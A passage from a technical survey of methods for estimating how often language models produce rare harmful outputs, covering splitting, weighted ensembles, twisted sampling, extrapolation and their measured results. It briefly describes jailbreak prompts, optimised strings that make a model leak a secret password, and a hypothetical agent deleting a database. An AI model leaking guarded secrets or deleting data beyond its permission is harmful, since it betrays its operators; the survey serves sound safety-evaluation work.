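| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order, in 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 60 times slower) |

For single tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method reduced computing time on GPT-2 Small by an average factor of more than 800. In the first row of the table, the time falls from about 25 days on one graphics processor to 37 minutes. Training takes the same time however common the event is, so it is wasted on events that direct sampling would find quickly.

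Simpler proposals, which added one fixed vector to the network's internal activity or its output scores, lost more of their advantage when the evaluator wanted greater accuracy. The method also did somewhat worse on Gemma 2, needing 1,445 samples for 10-token texts, compared with 349 on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger vocabulary may be one reason.

The estimates remain rough. With 128 samples after training, the quantile log error for GPT-2 events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. The example with blunt and hedged replies would have a smaller error of 1.0, even though its estimates nearly always miss 90% of the harmful probability. An error of this size may be acceptable for distinguishing a harm that occurs once in a million replies from one that occurs once in a billion. It is too large to show that a model meets a specific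 threshold unless the estimate is far below that threshold.

It is unclear whether the method would work for events such as "the reply helps someone commit fraud". A token event has an obvious surrogate, and the answer is easy to verify. For more complicated failures, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a step that every version of the failure must include. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate could reward delete commands.

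They tried a small version of this by training a proposal to produce the token "connect", then using it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew when the event required additional tokens or when other tokens could satisfy it. The second mismatch is more dangerous for an audit because the training never pushes the proposal towards the alternatives. If the surrogate rewards delete commands but the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, the proposal may hardly ever produce an overwrite, and the estimate will probably be too low without any sign of this in the importance weights.

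## Reaching rare outputs in stages

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, copying the partial samples that come closer to the event and dropping the rest. This reduces the number of samples needed because an event that happens one time in ten takes very few samples to measure, and a probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six probabilities of 0.1. Suppose a reply can only become harmful by passing through six stages, and has a 0.1 probability of passing each stage once it has passed the one before. An evaluator starts 1,000 replies, and about 100 pass the first stage. The evaluator copies those until there are 1,000 again, lets the model continue each copy separately, and does the same at every later stage. The estimate is the product of the fractions that passed each of the six stages.

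Each fraction has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the samples at each stage are independent, the six relative variances add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million replies for the same precision, compared with 6,000 partial replies here. Splitting those 6,000 evenly between two larger steps, each with a probability of 0.001, would raise the relative standard error to 88%.

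Real samples aren't independent, because the 1,000 replies in the second stage share about 100 beginnings. If a few of those beginnings are much more likely than the others to lead to harm, the error will be larger than 23%.

The evaluator also needs a way to define the stages. If the event is a score above some threshold, adaptive multilevel splitting can set them automatically. The algorithm picks each intermediate threshold from the scores of the current samples, drops the samples below it, copies the survivors and then randomly alters the copies so that they differ (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly uses intermediate events of increasing severity. A simpler option for a single prompt is to pause every few tokens and decide which partial replies to copy, which is possible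 because a language model writes from left to right.

### Weighted Ensemble

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind. Each partial reply has a weight equal to the share of the model's probability it represents.

1. Start N empty replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
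2. Let the original model extend every reply by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial replies into groups that seem to have similar chances of becoming harmful.
4. Give each group a number of places (in the experiments, about the same number for every group). Fill each place by drawing a reply from the group at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Divide the group's total weight equally among the places.
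5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose that 20 tokens into 1,000 replies, 990 have started to refuse and 10 have started to comply. Weighted Ensemble continues 500 replies from each group, giving each refusal a weight of 0.00198 and each compliant reply a weight of 0.00002. If a compliant beginning leads to harm one time in 1,000 and a refusal never does, the true probability of harm is 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling would continue only 10 compliant beginnings, so Weighted Ensemble produces 50 times as many harmful replies on average. Each harmful reply adds only 0.00002 to the estimate, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

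The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the replies. A reply with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, gets n × w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is w, the same as the reply had before. Since the original model writes every continuation, the expected total weight of the harmful replies at the end equals their true probability.

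The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance is a sum over all the checkpoints and groups, in which a group typically contributes

(1/N) × (π²/α) × (U + V).

π is the probability that the model's partial reply belongs to the group, and α is the group's share of the places. V measures how much the chances of harm differ between replies in the same group, and U measures how much those chances typically change by the next checkpoint. The start contributes only a U term. A good grouping puts replies with similar chances of harm together, which makes V small, and gives many places to improbable groups whose outcome is still uncertain. In the example, the formula gives a variance about 48 times lower than that of direct sampling with the same number of replies.

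### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Another approach is to train a function to estimate each partial reply's prospects. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, introduced this for language models. They start from a target distribution of the form

P(y) φ(y) / Z,

where φ scores complete replies. If φ is the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, then Z is the probability of an unsafe reply. The learned function, called a twist and written ψ, scores partial replies. The sampler keeps K of them and repeats three steps for every token.

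1. Draw the next token of each reply from a proposal q.
2. Give the reply a weight of P(token)/q(token) × ψ(reply with the new token)/ψ(reply without it). At the last token, φ replaces ψ in the numerator.
3. Draw K replies from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to these weights.

The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights at each token. A bad twist doesn't bias it, because along any one reply each ψ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so the twists cancel and leave only φ. The proposal can be the original model, or the original model with each next-token probability multiplied by ψ and rescaled over the vocabulary.

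The perfect twist is the probability that a reply with a given beginning will be unsafe. In the three-bit model, where unsafe outputs start and end with 1, this probability is 5/9 after a first bit of 1 and zero after a first bit of 0. A sampler that used the perfect twist would always choose 1 first, with a weight of 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. Every later weight would be 1, so a single sample would give the exact probability of an unsafe output.

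But before the first bit, the perfect twist is 5/18, which is the number the evaluator wants. Yang and colleagues make this point about language models in general. Computing the perfect twist for any beginning requires a sum over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of 10 tokens. Anyone who could compute the perfect twist would not need to sample. Practical methods have to approximate it. This is hard when the event is rare because, as Yang and colleagues point out, Zhao's training method needs examples of the event.

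Zhao and colleagues also bound ln Z from both sides. As in bidirectional Monte Carlo, the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target distribution. The gap between the bounds limits how far the sampler's distribution can be from the target.

An evaluator may already have the exact sample that the upper bound needs, because any unsafe reply from ordinary direct sampling is a random draw from the model's unsafe replies. If the staged sampler has missed the kind of harm that this reply represents, the upper bound will probably be far above the lower one. This check isn't available for a harm that has never appeared in direct sampling.

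Learning the twist in stages may help with the shortage of examples. An adaptive multilevel scheme can begin with a milder event, such as slightly rude text, and raise the threshold as samples of more extreme text become available. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026), by four of the researchers behind Weighted Ensemble, combines the two ideas. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues class it among the methods that still require constructing a proposal. The main comparisons in that paper use Zhao's original version, so they don't show how much the levels help.

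### Toxic stories and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on toxic stories, among other tasks, and found it effective at producing undesirable outputs. Liu and colleagues used the same set-up to test how well several methods estimate probabilities. They used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and a classifier that scores toxicity. In one test, the story began with a girl finding a huge old cabinet in the living room. Each method used 14,336 samples per run.

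The first row below is calculated from the reference probability. The gain is the number of direct samples that one sample from the method is worth. Liu and colleagues give it only for Weighted Ensemble, and the other two are calculated from the reported spread.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of one run (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
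| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by internal activity, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 13% | 0.47 |
| Steered proposal of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 11% | 0.63 |

Grouping stories by toxicity alone worked badly because the score measures only how toxic the text is so far, and most stories score about equally low after a few words. The network's internal activity can contain earlier signs that a text will become toxic. The best version therefore grouped stories by similar internal activity up to the eighth checkpoint and by toxicity after that.

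A gain of 2.16 is modest, and it is the best result from several groupings. Another version that used internal activity had a gain of only 1.01. Even the best version's standard deviation was about one and a half times its mean estimate, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of the probability, somewhere around 10⁻⁵. However, the best version nearly always found some toxic stories, which direct sampling with the same budget usually wouldn't.

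The paper also ranks the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference, but the reference is too imprecise to support this ranking. Its probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. This interval includes the average of every method except random grouping, which is just above it.

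The tests on larger models used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the results for Llama, with standard deviations over five runs. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Type of request | Harmful replies in 10,000 direct samples | Expected standard deviation of 1,024 direct samples | Weighted Ensemble estimate | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimate |
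|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 0.50 points | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 1.18% ± 0.54 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.60 points | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.79% ± 0.42 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.16 points | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0 |

Weighted Ensemble was more accurate than twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but on the first two requests it was no more precise than direct sampling would have been. It did better on the third and rarest request, although five runs are too few to measure the improvement well. All of these harms are common enough to estimate by direct sampling.

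The zero in the last row is odd because five runs of direct sampling would have produced about 13 harmful replies. The learned twist must have steered the model away from them, which may reflect poor training on a small budget more than a limit of the method.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes, because an evaluator can reuse its samples. All the text comes from the original model, so the weights stay valid for any event. Liu and colleagues tested this with another story by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the old samples, estimates from the versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activity were within about 2% of the new reference. Estimates from the twisted and steered methods were about 60% too low, because these methods had concentrated on the most toxic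 stories.

### Rewriting whole texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete text and keep rewriting parts of it. They choose a score φ that measures closeness to the rare event and sample from tilted versions of the model,

P_λ(y) = P(y) exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ).

This has the same form as a reward-tilted distribution. A negative λ favours high scores, and λ = 0 gives the original model. To draw samples without knowing Z(λ), the method cuts the current text at a random token, has the original model write a new ending, and compares the scores. It keeps the new text if the tilt favours it, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(−λ × the change in φ), assuming that both texts have the same length. At λ = −0.1, a new ending that lowers the score by 1.35 has an 87% chance of acceptance. The model's own probabilities cancel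 because the model writes the new ending, so the method needs only completions from the model, and an outsider could use it on a closed model.

Each value of λ produces texts with a different range of scores. To recover the original probabilities, Dorman and colleagues pool all the texts and give each one the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ α_k exp(−λ_k φ(y)) / Z(λ_k),

where the sum runs over the values of λ, and α_k is the share of texts drawn at λ_k. The partition functions are unknown, but each Z(λ_j) must equal the average of w(y) exp(−λ_j φ(y)) over the pooled texts. This gives one equation for each unknown, and a program solves them all together. Z(0) = 1 sets the overall scale. The method works only if neighbouring values of λ produce overlapping ranges of scores, because the overlap shows how common one range is relative to the next. The event probability is then the sum of the weights of the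 texts in which the event happens, divided by the total number of texts.

This method was tested on TinyStories-8M, with 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros. One score was the automated readability index, which estimates how old a reader must be to understand a text. A value of 1 corresponds to ages five to six, and 14 to a university student. A model trained on children's stories should rarely produce text with a high score. The experiment used ten strengths of tilt in each direction. The analysis discarded the first tenth of each run and left out any tilt at which parallel runs disagreed too much, which left about 7 million of 8 million texts. Generating them took over 400 million tokens, about as many as the 4.2 million direct samples used for comparison.

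The rewriting method gave estimates for scores that never appeared in the direct samples. In conference slides, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The improvement is in how rare an event the method can reach, not in accuracy. Nobody has independently checked the values near 10⁻¹⁴, and direct sampling would need about 10¹⁶ texts to measure such a probability to within 10%. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some of the rarest estimates changed by almost their full value. They conclude that the results are probably of the right order of magnitude.

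Reading the samples also showed that many of the highest-scoring texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in "Trurururu". The readability index rises with the average number of characters per word, so one very long nonsense word makes a text look advanced. Someone who saw only the probability might have wrongly concluded that the model occasionally writes university-level prose.

Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events whose true probabilities they knew. For events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it never produced a text containing the event. The method competes with their own, Iterative Unalignment, but knowing the true probabilities makes their test stronger than the original one. They attribute the failure to the small size of the changes, which makes isolated groups of texts hard to reach. A cut near the end of a text leaves most of it unchanged, while a cut near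 the beginning is almost the same as drawing a new direct sample.

The two results may be compatible. Readability can increase a little with each rewrite, so the tilt can favor more readable texts at every step. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that if a property is absent from nearly all texts, the evaluator has to build a smoothly varying score to use in its place. The later test suggests that even a useful score may not be enough.

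### Events that come without warning

Every staged method depends on some sign that the event is getting closer. Suppose an agent works normally for 200 steps and then, with probability one in a million, runs a command that deletes a database. If nothing in the first 200 steps makes the deletion more or less likely, there is no reason to copy one partial run instead of another. The first 200 stages each have probability 1 and the last has probability one in a million, so the staged method is no more efficient than direct sampling.

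Staging can require more samples than direct sampling. Suppose an evaluator uses the earlier grouping, where one group has 99% of the probability, the other has 1%, and each gets half the places, but harm is equally likely in both and has no early signs. By the variance formula, Weighted Ensemble then needs about twice as many samples as direct sampling. The random groups in the toxic-story test needed between five and six times as many, because each round of copying added noise without adding information.

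The other two methods fail in slightly different ways. When rewriting whole texts, the tilt gives no text extra weight until the event happens, so each rewrite is no more likely to produce it than a direct sample. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can still raise the probability of the harmful token at the moment it could appear, but that is ordinary importance sampling, and the twist must be trained on examples of the event to favour the right token.

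The network's internal activity sometimes gives a warning before the text does, but it can't reveal the result of each token's random draw in advance, because the draw happens outside the network. If the harm depends on a single known token, the step-by-step sum that Yang and colleagues used for their reference values doesn't need such a warning.

The estimate is most misleading when only some harmful replies give a warning. In the example with 1,000 replies, suppose that replies that start as refusals also turn harmful, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The true probability of harm is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵. With 500 refusals left, a run has only a 0.5% chance of including one that turns harmful. If it does, that reply adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true probability. There is a 95% chance that ten runs all miss this kind of harm, in which case the expected value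 of their average is about half the true probability.

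## Estimating over many prompts and extrapolating to rarer events

Most of the methods so far estimate the probability of harm on one prompt. Across a population of prompts, the probability is Σ D(x) p(x), where D(x) is again each prompt's share and p(x) is its event probability. Very different sets of event probabilities can give the same total. If every prompt has a p(x) of one in a million, the evaluator can use any prompt but must sample many replies. The total is the same when one prompt in a million always produces harm and the rest never do, but then one reply per prompt is enough and the evaluator has to find that prompt.

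Direct sampling works the same way in both cases. The evaluator repeatedly draws a prompt from D and one reply to it. The rule of three applies as before. Importance sampling over prompts is harder because the weight of a prompt is D(x) divided by its probability under the proposal. Logs of real traffic contain prompts but not their probabilities, so researchers have often used artificial distributions whose probabilities they can compute.

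Any error in the prompt distribution D carries over to the estimate. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language that the evaluator left out of D, and 1% of these prompts lead to harm. They add 10⁻⁶ to the true probability, but the estimate will miss this contribution however many samples the evaluator draws.

### Searching for prompts or recombining activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of the problem, where the event is that a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token. With greedy decoding, each prompt either produces that token or doesn't, so all the randomness is in the prompt. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. Each distribution picks its tokens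 independently, so D(x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

The reference values come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution. The estimation methods were tested on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the bottom of that range appears only about four times in the reference sample, so its reference value is rough. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

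Two of the methods search for prompts that trigger the target token, then reweight those prompts. One uses the gradient of the target token's score to identify individual prompt tokens that seem to favour the target, and raises their probability. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Finding an example of an event can be infeasible even when its probability is easy to estimate, as with the cryptographic hash function above. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need an example. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the network's last internal vector on a random sample of prompts and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real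 vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

For example, suppose the event happens when the two parts sum to more than 10, and three prompts give the pairs (6, 3), (0, 6) and (0, 0). None of the three sums exceeds 10. The parts are uncorrelated, and of the nine possible combinations only 6 + 6 = 12 exceeds 10, so the estimate is 1/9. This is a good estimate if the parts are independent, but if a first part of 6 never occurs with a second part of 6, the true probability could be zero.

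Both search methods did better than recombination, which did better than direct sampling. The token-by-token adjustment worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But this setting favors searching, because the prompts have a simple formula and the event is a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

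### Charging more for underestimates

The ranking also depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate e is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and the search methods often return zero, so Wu and Hilton passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator estimating a real rare event wouldn't have.

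In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) score the raw estimates instead. Their loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes an estimate ten times too high as much as one ten times too low. The table shows how the choice of α can reverse the ranking of two invented methods.

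| Method | Average loss, α = 1.5 | Average loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Exact for two tokens in three, ten times too low for the third | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The same thing happened with real estimators when Parulekar and Liu compared the earlier methods with their own, which applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the network's internal vectors. Their method ranks the vectors by how far the target token's score is below the highest score, then copies some of them and changes the copies at random. To keep the changed copies realistic, it first fits a probability distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to vectors from real prompts.

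With α = 1.5, their method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination had the lowest loss. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss with α = 2 penalizes overestimates only lightly.

Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing the estimator to suit the use, so someone auditing catastrophic risks might prefer one that tends to overestimate. That is reasonable as long as the evaluator chooses α before seeing the results. But recombination may not overestimate on another model. If the two parts of the vector tended to be extreme together, treating them as independent would make the estimate too low.

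The splitting method has its own bias because it estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution instead of the real one, and more samples don't remove this error. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on the hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails. The method also produces vectors instead of prompts, so an evaluator gets no example of a prompt that causes the failure and can't check that one exists.

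### Estimating from the weights alone

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which has since concentrated on estimating what a network does without running it on samples. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the conjecture behind this research, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that working from a network's weights can always give estimates at least as good as those from sampling, for the same amount of computation.

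A single artificial neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it outputs the input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. We can calculate from formulas, without sampling, that its average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and that its output exceeds 3 with probability 0.13%. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate the approximate means and covariances of the neurons' outputs layer by layer, with higher-order corrections for departures from a bell curve.

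The rare-event tests used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and estimated the probability that a final value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no events. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

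These networks were untrained and had random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates structure that the approximations ignore, and that particular high-order corrections can matter a great deal in a trained network. The Center hopes to follow a network through training and record which corrections matter as they arise. Its researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it, according to the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. They would also have to learn the distribution of real prompts from data. The work so far shows that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate a rare event, but it can't yet give an auditor an estimate for a language model.

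### Models available only through an interface

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, which needs access only to a model's prompts and replies. It defines its own distribution of prompts using a surrogate, a second language model whose vocabulary can be inspected.

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens.
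3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and send the resulting text to the audited model.

This gives every prompt a definite probability, but the prompts don't imitate what users write. The advantage is that small changes to the 200 numbers make small changes to the prompt, which splitting requires.

Eshra and colleagues studied two failures that waste computing power, extremely long replies and endless repetition. For long replies, each stage has a higher length threshold. The method runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest replies, and makes small random changes to them to produce 900 more prompts whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of those 100. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1³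 × 0.335, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 replies, and direct sampling of the same number would have found about one that long.

| Audited model | Surrogate | Probability of a reply of 20,000 tokens or more | Replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 (200 out of 200) | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
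| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

The two Nemotron rows differ by a factor of 59, although only the prompts changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the failures occur in deployment. Readers can still use the results to compare models when the surrogate is fixed. Across the ten open-weight models, the probability of an overlong reply to prompts from Qwen3-0.6B ranged from 0.0013 to 1.

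Even that comparison needs care when it includes commercial systems. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the filter accounts for part of the model's low probability. Direct sampling agreed with the staged estimates in the four cases that Eshra and colleagues checked, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

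### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All the methods for real language models so far either find examples of the event or build synthetic ones. Extrapolation instead uses prompts on which the event is still unlikely and estimates how fast the risk rises towards the riskiest prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for each of a few hundred prompts, then forecast the highest value among tens of thousands of prompts.

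Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the far tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extended to higher scores.

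Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, Q(n) is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. An evaluator whose riskiest prompt leads to harm once in 10,000 replies would therefore forecast that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that leads to harm in about one in ten replies.

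A p(x) as low as 10⁻⁸ is hard to measure. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly used proxies for p(x) that take one run of the network. One proxy is the probability of a particular harmful sentence. Another is the probability of that sentence's most informative word, given the words before it. Both miss replies that give the same information in different words. The share of sampled replies that contain the key word is the most realistic measure, but it takes far more computation, so they used it only in a smaller experiment.

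The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The bell-curve baseline fits all the scores instead of only the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error, straight line through the top ten | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) in the deployment set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
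| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 evaluation prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, which is large, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In the smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in the highest p(x) was only 0.17, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether that value would exceed one half.

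Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and the deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but they could not check forecasts at that scale. They also didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour after release, as attackers do.

### When the unseen prompts are of another kind

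The straight line can fail even if the source of prompts never changes. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains a jailbreak that works 90% of the time. There is a 95% chance that the 1,000 evaluation prompts include none of these. The ten highest scores then come entirely from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for the highest p(x) among 100,000 prompts is still 10%. But those 100,000 prompts would include about five jailbreaks, so the highest p(x) would be at least 90%. The line may still fit the ten points perfectly, because none of them comes from a jailbreak prompt.

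Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, produced this failure with a language model. They put a password in the model's instructions, told it never to reveal the password, and measured the probability that its next token would be the password. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few contained strings that an optimiser had designed to make the model leak it. They set the proportions so that the optimised strings would almost never appear in the evaluation set but would almost always appear in the larger deployment set. In one illustrative case, the forecast score for the riskiest deployment prompt was −0.04, which corresponds to a 35% chance of a leak, while the actual score was 2.6, which corresponds to 93%.

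They show that without a missing group of this kind, the method usually overestimates the risk. Even when the tail has exactly the assumed shape, a line through the top ten scores tends to overestimate the highest score in the deployment set. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were likewise too high about two times in three. The assumption about the tail's shape is less dependable. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the tails of several measures, including reply length and toxicity, varied greatly between measures and between sample sizes. The success of a line for one harm is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

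One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures become predictable. In the password task, this cut the forecast's squared error in log-probability by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, the training prompts included the optimised strings, with different passwords, whereas a developer can't train on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Interpolating between a safe and a less safe model

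An evaluator can also extrapolate across models instead of prompts. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the audited model with a version that rarely refuses. At each token, they combine the scores that go into the softmax:

mixed score = α × audited model's score + (1 − α) × altered model's score.

The mixture is the altered model at α = 0 and the audited model at α = 1. Researchers measure how often it complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extend the trend to α = 1. If it complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, a straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives 10⁻⁶ at α = 1.

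They tested this on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of them the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The method did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling drew from the altered model alone, without the tuned mixture that Angell and colleagues used. The test measures only whether the method ranks riskier requests above safer ones. Estimates that were all 100 times too low would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show how accurate the probabilities are.

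Pernice and Aranguri report the straight line as an observation, and it may not hold elsewhere. A single harmful word should follow a straight line. The mixture's odds of choosing that word over a harmless one are the audited model's odds to the power α, times the altered model's odds to the power 1 − α, so the logarithm of the odds is linear in α. But each harmful word has its own line, and their total can curve.

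A reader's comment on their article gives a case where this matters. The audited model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The altered model says "numbskull" often but almost never "buffoon". If "often" means about half the time, the rate of "numbskull" falls steadily from one half to 10⁻⁶ as α rises, while "buffoon" stays near 10⁻⁵ throughout. "Buffoon" becomes the more common insult only above α = 0.83, where both are far too rare to show up in 100 replies per setting. The evaluator therefore sees a straight line and reports about one insult in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

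The same gap ruined the importance-sampling estimate for blunt and hedged replies, and in neither case can it be detected from the data. Repeating the procedure with several differently altered models would help only if at least one of them made the missing insult more likely.

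## Testing an estimate and wording the audit's finding

An estimate can be precise and repeatable but still wrong. Missing the "buffoon" replies and missing the hedged replies each led to steady estimates that were about ten times too low, and nothing in the samples showed the error. So before publishing an estimate, an evaluator should look for evidence outside the run that produced it.

### Events with known answers

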